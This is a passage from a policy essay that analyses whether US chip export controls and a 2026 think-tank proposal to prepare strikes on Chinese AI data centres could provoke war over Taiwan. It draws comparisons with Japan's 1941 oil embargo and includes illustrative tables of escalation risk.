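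There is little evidence that Beijing sees chip controls as a reason to invade Taiwan. The clearest Chinese statement linking chips to an invasion is still Chen Wenling's call in June 2022 to seize TSMC. Copeland, apparently describing the same remarks, reports that Chen proposed this only if Washington imposed sanctions like those on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. Chip controls are far narrower than those sanctions, and Chen spoke before the controls existed. China's government has answered American technology restrictions mostly in kind, with its own export controls on rare earth metals and magnets in 2025.

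### Japan and the oil embargo of 1941

People who fear that controls will lead to war usually cite Japan in 1941. The Washington Examiner's *Biden’s justified semiconductor restrictions bring a war with China closer* makes the comparison but supports the controls. *Japan’s Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) gives a detailed account of the Japanese case.

In July 1941 Japanese forces, already at war in China, occupied southern French Indochina, from which they could reach the oil of the Dutch East Indies. President Franklin Roosevelt responded by freezing Japanese assets in the United States. He meant to keep some oil flowing, because he expected a complete embargo to provoke an attack on the Indies. But Japanese buyers needed a licence from the State Department and a currency permit from the Treasury, and hardline officials refused every request. When Roosevelt found out, he let the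 embargo stand.

The American embargo cut off about 80 per cent of Japan's oil supply, leaving it with stocks for 18 to 24 months, or less if it went to war. In November 1941 the prime minister, Hideki Tojo, told colleagues that the military would have no fuel within two years and that Japan would become a "third-class nation" if it waited. Washington would restore trade only if Japan left Indochina and China and gave up its alliance with Germany. Japan instead attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December to protect its conquest of Southeast Asia. Dean Acheson, one of the officials behind the embargo, had believed that any rational Japanese leader would expect such an attack to end in disaster.

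Copeland argues that China could follow the same path, because its hopes of catching up with the United States depend on Taiwanese chips, as Japan's position depended on oil. He thinks Chinese leaders who expected to lose access might decide to take the island immediately. Six weeks after he published this, the United States cut off China's access to the best chips, and China has not attacked in the four years since. That counts against a simple version of the theory, although Chinese companies have had ways around the controls, including the remote access that Washington is now trying to stop.

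The comparison with the oil embargo on Japan is weakest on the physical facts. Japan burned its oil, so its power shrank each day it waited. Chips keep working for years, and China can add to its stock from its own fabs and whatever it can still import. The American asset freeze and similar measures by Britain and the Netherlands destroyed half to three-quarters of Japan's foreign trade, whereas the chip controls cover a narrow range of goods.

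Japan could also solve its problem by conquest, because whoever holds an oil well can pump from it. War on the Rocks groups Japan's seizure of the fields with older wars for resources that an invader could extract. Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) calls Taiwan's fabs a "hollow prize" if they lose their foreign suppliers, but China could still gain by destroying them. Japan had no such option, because the United States produced 63 per cent of the world's oil at home and would have been little affected by losing the Indies' 3 per cent.

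China has an alternative to war that Japan lacked. According to ChinaTalk's *What the Lead Up to Pearl Harbor Says About US-China Relations Today*, an interview with the historian Michael Barnhart, self-reliance was Japan's main foreign policy goal before the war. Japan had to conquer territory to get it, but China can try to build its own chip industry. Thompson expects this to be slow and difficult, but points out that China has plenty of money and knows that the machines it lacks can be made. Chinese leaders can hold off on war as long as they expect the effort to succeed.

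The political side of the comparison is stronger. Record thinks Japan's ambitions had probably made war inevitable by the end of 1941, which would mean that the embargo affected the war's timing more than it caused the war. Chip controls could similarly bring forward a war over Taiwan that China wanted for other reasons. They could also harden as the embargo did. Since January 2026, officials have decided each application to sell H200s to China separately, so they could turn a partial restriction into a complete one by refusing them all. Acheson was wrongly confident that Japan would not dare to attack, which is a reason not to rely on nuclear weapons to keep China cautious.

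### One country's relief and the other's alarm

In McCormack and Pascoe's model, only one state worries about decline, but the United States and China could both do so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that either would go to war rather than let its chance of winning a later war fall by more than 0.2, the limit in Schram's example for a state that cannot hassle. Export controls shift the balance towards the United States.

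| Expected shift without controls | Effect of controls | Resulting shift | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| China gains 0.25 | None | China gains 0.25 | United States attacks |
| China gains 0.25 | 0.15 | China gains 0.10 | Peace |
| China gains 0.25 | 0.50 | United States gains 0.25 | China attacks |
| United States gains 0.10 | None | United States gains 0.10 | Peace |
| United States gains 0.10 | 0.15 | United States gains 0.25 | China attacks |

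Controls that shift power by 0.15 toward the United States prevent a war if China is rising but cause one if the United States is rising. In the second case, the United States already had no motive for preventive war, and the controls push the shift against China past the limit it will accept without fighting. That limit equals the two sides' combined losses from war, and the controls may also lower it. If they leave China with 0.05 less to lose when Taiwan's fabs stop, either side would go to war over a shift of more than 0.15.

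If the United States suddenly took a large lead in AI, China would be the state facing decline, and chip export controls would add to its fear. American officials, by contrast, defend the controls as a way to keep a rising China from catching up.

Thompson and Copeland both suggest selling China chips while withholding the most advanced machines for making them, so that China keeps a stake in Taiwan's fabs. *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors* (Pottinger, 2023) examines a similar restriction on tools as a way to prolong China's reliance on imports, but warns that it could be costly. Selling chips while restricting tools would give China more reason to leave the fabs alone, but also more compute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If American leaders came to agree with him, chip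 sales that made China less likely to attack Taiwan would make the United States more likely to consider attacking Chinese data centres.

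## The 2026 proposal to prepare strikes on Chinese data centres

Jacob Stokes, an American analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has asked his government to prepare for that decision. In *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026, he considers how AGI might change the rivalry between the United States and China. He assumes that AGI is close or already exists, without predicting when it will arrive, and works through the choices each government would face. The danger to Taiwan comes mostly from a China that fears falling behind, but Stokes also considers a United States that fears the same.

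Stokes served on then-Vice-President Joe Biden's national security staff, according to *Jacob Stokes Bio* (2024) from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China. He had also written a report on how China's nuclear build-up affects Taiwan.

### What Stokes recommends

None of Stokes's nine recommendations is to bomb China. The closest is that the US government hold a "scenario exercise" to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He also wants officials to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems, keep American technology out of Chinese AI, discuss AGI with China and with allies, and prepare to copy or steal the technology if China develops AGI first. The rest cover matters such as investment and AGI's effects on society.

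He wants officials to examine the feasibility of military strikes, along with diplomacy, espionage and cyberattack, in case a surprise breakthrough brings China to AGI, or close to it, before the United States. WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), a German press report, gives robotics as his example of where the breakthrough might come from. Any US strikes would target the data centres that train and run the Chinese system, possibly before the system was finished. Officials would have to decide which buildings to hit and with what weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war.

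Stokes is therefore asking the United States to plan for strikes, but Developpez.com's *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* quotes him in French as writing that bombing would be the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. At an online event on 3 September, he said that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions.

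Stokes's list of measures runs from mild to severe, like the MAIM ladder, but the executive summary does not require Washington to exhaust one before trying the next. He seems to consider cyberattack much safer than bombing. Wilkins (2026) quotes his view that cyberattacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*.

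Stealing the technology could be even more useful. The United States has more compute than China, so it could run a stolen Chinese model on a large scale and close the gap without destroying anything. But, as Stokes acknowledges, American intelligence agencies have not for decades organised themselves to steal technological secrets.

The executive summary and introduction warn that the race for AGI could increase the risk of military conflict, but they do not mention Taiwan, Chinese retaliation or nuclear weapons. WinFuture's account does not mention Taiwan either. Stokes discusses retaliation in the passage on cyberattacks. He told the online event that officials should study AGI as an earlier generation studied nuclear weapons, working back from the science to the policy, but this comparison does not address how a nuclear-armed China would respond to a strike.

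### American and Chinese reactions

Several headlines made the proposal sound more definite than it was. WinFuture reported in its headline that the United States was being told to bomb China's data centres, but its article begins by saying that Stokes advises the government to examine far-reaching measures.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the non-profit Project on Government Oversight, warned that strikes could start a war between two nuclear powers. He thought it reckless to attack data centres over how China might or might not use them. This objection is strongest against a strike before China has AGI, when the United States would be acting on a forecast. Waiting would provide better evidence, but by then Chinese engineers could have copied the finished system to other sites, and bombing the original data centre would achieve much less.

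A commentary on the Chinese news site Guancha (2026), which also ran in Chinese Press, a newspaper for overseas Chinese, called the proposal utterly reckless. It conceded that a think tank's report is not American policy, but argued that publicly discussing such attacks poisons the atmosphere and that competition in technology is no reason for war. According to WinFuture, Chinese state media likened using force against civilian infrastructure to terrorism. The headline of a Kankan News (2026) interview with Peng Jiahao of the Shanghai AI research institute attributed the talk of attacks to American anxiety.

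These reactions are poor evidence of what the Chinese government believes, since newspapers would have condemned the idea whether or not officials took it seriously. Guancha's concession suggests that at least some Chinese commentators can distinguish a proposal from an actual plan. They might find it harder to do so if American agencies began collecting the intelligence Stokes wants and Beijing found out.

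The proposal came at an awkward time for diplomacy. Trump and Xi had discussed AI in Beijing in May and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, and they were due to meet again in September. Stokes supports such talks, but critics cited by WinFuture feared that Washington's discussion of strikes would harden positions. Both governments could talk about AI while preparing for the worst, as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons. However, Chinese negotiators would have reason to wonder whether information they gave about a data centre might help the Americans target it.

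### Whether a strike would replace a wider war

The substitution claim holds only if leaders would otherwise start a large war. Suppose an American president believed that China was weeks from AGI and that every year of delay would leave the United States weaker. He might consider attacking China's armed forces while they were still beatable, unless he had a more limited option, which a plan to destroy a few data centres could provide. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall expects governments to become more tempted to start a war as they come to understand AGI's stakes.

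Stokes's own analysis makes this situation look unlikely. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state with AGI would still need to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence at a reasonable cost, and might fail. He also finds that AGI is a growing priority for Beijing but not the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley. If he is right, the United States would have months or years to respond to a Chinese breakthrough, and its leaders would have little reason to consider a general war.

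American officials would be more likely to choose between bombing the data centres and a milder measure, such as stealing the technology, attacking it with malware or speeding up American research. In that case, a strike would replace a safer measure. American officials faced a similar choice over China's nuclear plants in 1964.

That episode also offers the best defence of the exercise Stokes wants. Robert Johnson did this kind of planning in his 1964 study and found that each form of attack would achieve too little to justify the risk. A modern exercise could reach the same conclusion, and officials would do better to learn this before a crisis. In the RAND exercises that Predd and colleagues ran, participants' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which in turn depended on what they meant by AGI. Predd and colleagues add that the more aggressive responses would have required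 the government to bypass its normal procedures. An administration that had already settled on a definition and studied its options would be less likely to improvise a strike.

But planning also makes an attack easier to order, in a war over Taiwan as much as in a dispute about AI.

A secret strike plan can reassure an American president without frightening Chinese leaders. It might therefore bring some of the benefit of substitution with less provocation, which fits Schram's finding that a hidden improvement in hassling does not hurt the defender. However, a secret plan would not deter China from building AGI, and preparations on this scale might not stay secret.

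### What Beijing might do first

If Chinese leaders learned that the United States was preparing a strike, they could bury their data centres, spread the work over more sites, move key researchers, or strengthen air defences. These would be the least dangerous responses, and Frelinger and Mueller recommend that the United States build similar resilience. Such measures would also make a limited strike harder, because the United States would need to hit more places with heavier weapons.

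China could instead attack first, hitting the forces it expected to carry out the strike. American bases in Japan and on Guam are within range of Chinese missiles, but destroying them might not save the data centres. American bombers flew from Missouri to hit Fordow in June 2025, and submarines that China may be unable to find can launch cruise missiles. Attacking the bases would probably start the war China feared without preventing the strike, so it makes sense only if China is almost certain that an attack is coming.

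Attacking Taiwan would be even less useful as pre-emption, since the bombers would not come from there. Beijing could instead threaten to destroy the island's chip factories if American bombs fell on Chinese data centres. That might well deter the United States, which gets most of its advanced chips from Taiwan. But China would have to keep missiles ready to carry out the threat, and American commanders could not easily tell those preparations from preparations for an invasion.

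China would have a stronger reason to attack Taiwan after losing its data centres. American chip controls would slow China's replacement of the destroyed chips while American companies kept receiving new ones from TSMC, so the gap in compute would widen every month. Destroying TSMC's fabs would slow the growth of American compute, though it would not restore China's. China would also face less political backlash for starting a war, because the United States would already have started one.

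### Whether a strike on the mainland could stay limited

Beijing could hardly regard the bombing of data centres on its territory as a minor act. Stokes himself writes that it would cross a major threshold that neither the United States nor China has yet crossed in their relations. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* notes that most American and Chinese data centres lie within national borders, which protects them from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 without starting a world war, but those buildings stood in third countries, and Iran was already at war with the United States.

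The strike could stay limited only if the United States knew which buildings mattered and there were few of them. Stokes warns that the arrival of AGI may be "neither discrete nor observable". AGI is also defined loosely enough that people can already disagree about whether today's best systems qualify. A government unsure of its target might bomb many sites to be safe. If the breakthrough were in robotics, some of the important work might be in factories rather than data centres, adding more targets. The targeted buildings might also serve banks and hospitals, so each extra target would harm more people and make the attack look less like a strike on AI.

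American forces would also have to leave China's missiles alone, which military planners might resist because they would want to destroy the launchers China could use to hit back at Guam or Japan. China's DF-26 missiles can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, so Beijing might mistake an attack on their launchers or command centres for an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces (Foreign Policy, 2025). China had about 600 operational warheads in 2024, compared with an estimated 3,700 for the United States, and its leaders might use some of them early rather than risk losing them. A strike confined to data centres would avoid this danger but leave American pilots and bases more exposed to retaliation.

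Chinese leaders would need to believe that the attack was limited while it was still going on. Washington could tell them so over a hotline, but they might not trust a government that had just bombed them. The message would be more credible if the attack were a conventional strike on a few isolated buildings, and less so if it included strikes on radar stations along the bombers' route or a cyberattack that cut military communications.

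China would then need a response that satisfied its own public and that the United States could leave unanswered. A strike on American data centres would match the original attack most closely, but China has no long-range missile that Americans would recognise as conventional. It could instead launch cyberattacks, or attack American bases in the region, American-owned data centres in other countries, or Taiwan. Cyberattacks would probably carry the least risk of further escalation, though they might look like a weak response to the destruction of buildings on the mainland. Attacking Taiwan would let China damage American AI and act on its claim to the island at the same time, but the United States would find that response the hardest to accept.

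War games over Taiwan show how such an exchange could grow, although they begin with a Chinese invasion rather than an American strike. In one described by the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, the China team feared a nuclear attack on its invasion force. It threatened Guam and warned that allies hosting American nuclear-capable forces had made themselves legitimate nuclear targets. *Confronting Armageddon* (Cancian et al., 2024), a study based on 15 games, found that pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when the invasion was failing and defeat threatened Communist Party rule. American diplomacy did more than nuclear threats to dissuade the Chinese teams.

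Losing a few data centres would not by itself threaten the party's hold on power, so the pressure to use nuclear weapons should be much lower at the start. That pressure could rise sharply if China responded by invading Taiwan and the invasion went badly. The United States would therefore need to offer China a way to stop before that point, for example by promising not to strike again if China accepted inspections. Chinese leaders would have to trust that promise, which raises Fearon's commitment problem again.

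The promise would be hard to keep if China rebuilt. Suppose the United States wanted to delay Chinese AGI by a hypothetical four years and attacked again each time China recovered. If every strike carried the same chance of starting a general war, the total risk would depend heavily on how long each strike delayed China.

| Delay from each strike | Strikes needed | Total risk of war at 5% a strike | Total risk of war at 10% a strike |
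|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8 | 34% | 57% |
| 1 year | 4 | 19% | 34% |
| 2 years | 2 | 10% | 19% |

Chip controls might lengthen each delay, but China would also rebuild in places that were harder to hit. If each strike gains a year, then on these figures a policy of strikes makes general war less likely only if the chance of such a war over the four years without strikes was already above 19 per cent, or above 34 per cent at the higher risk.
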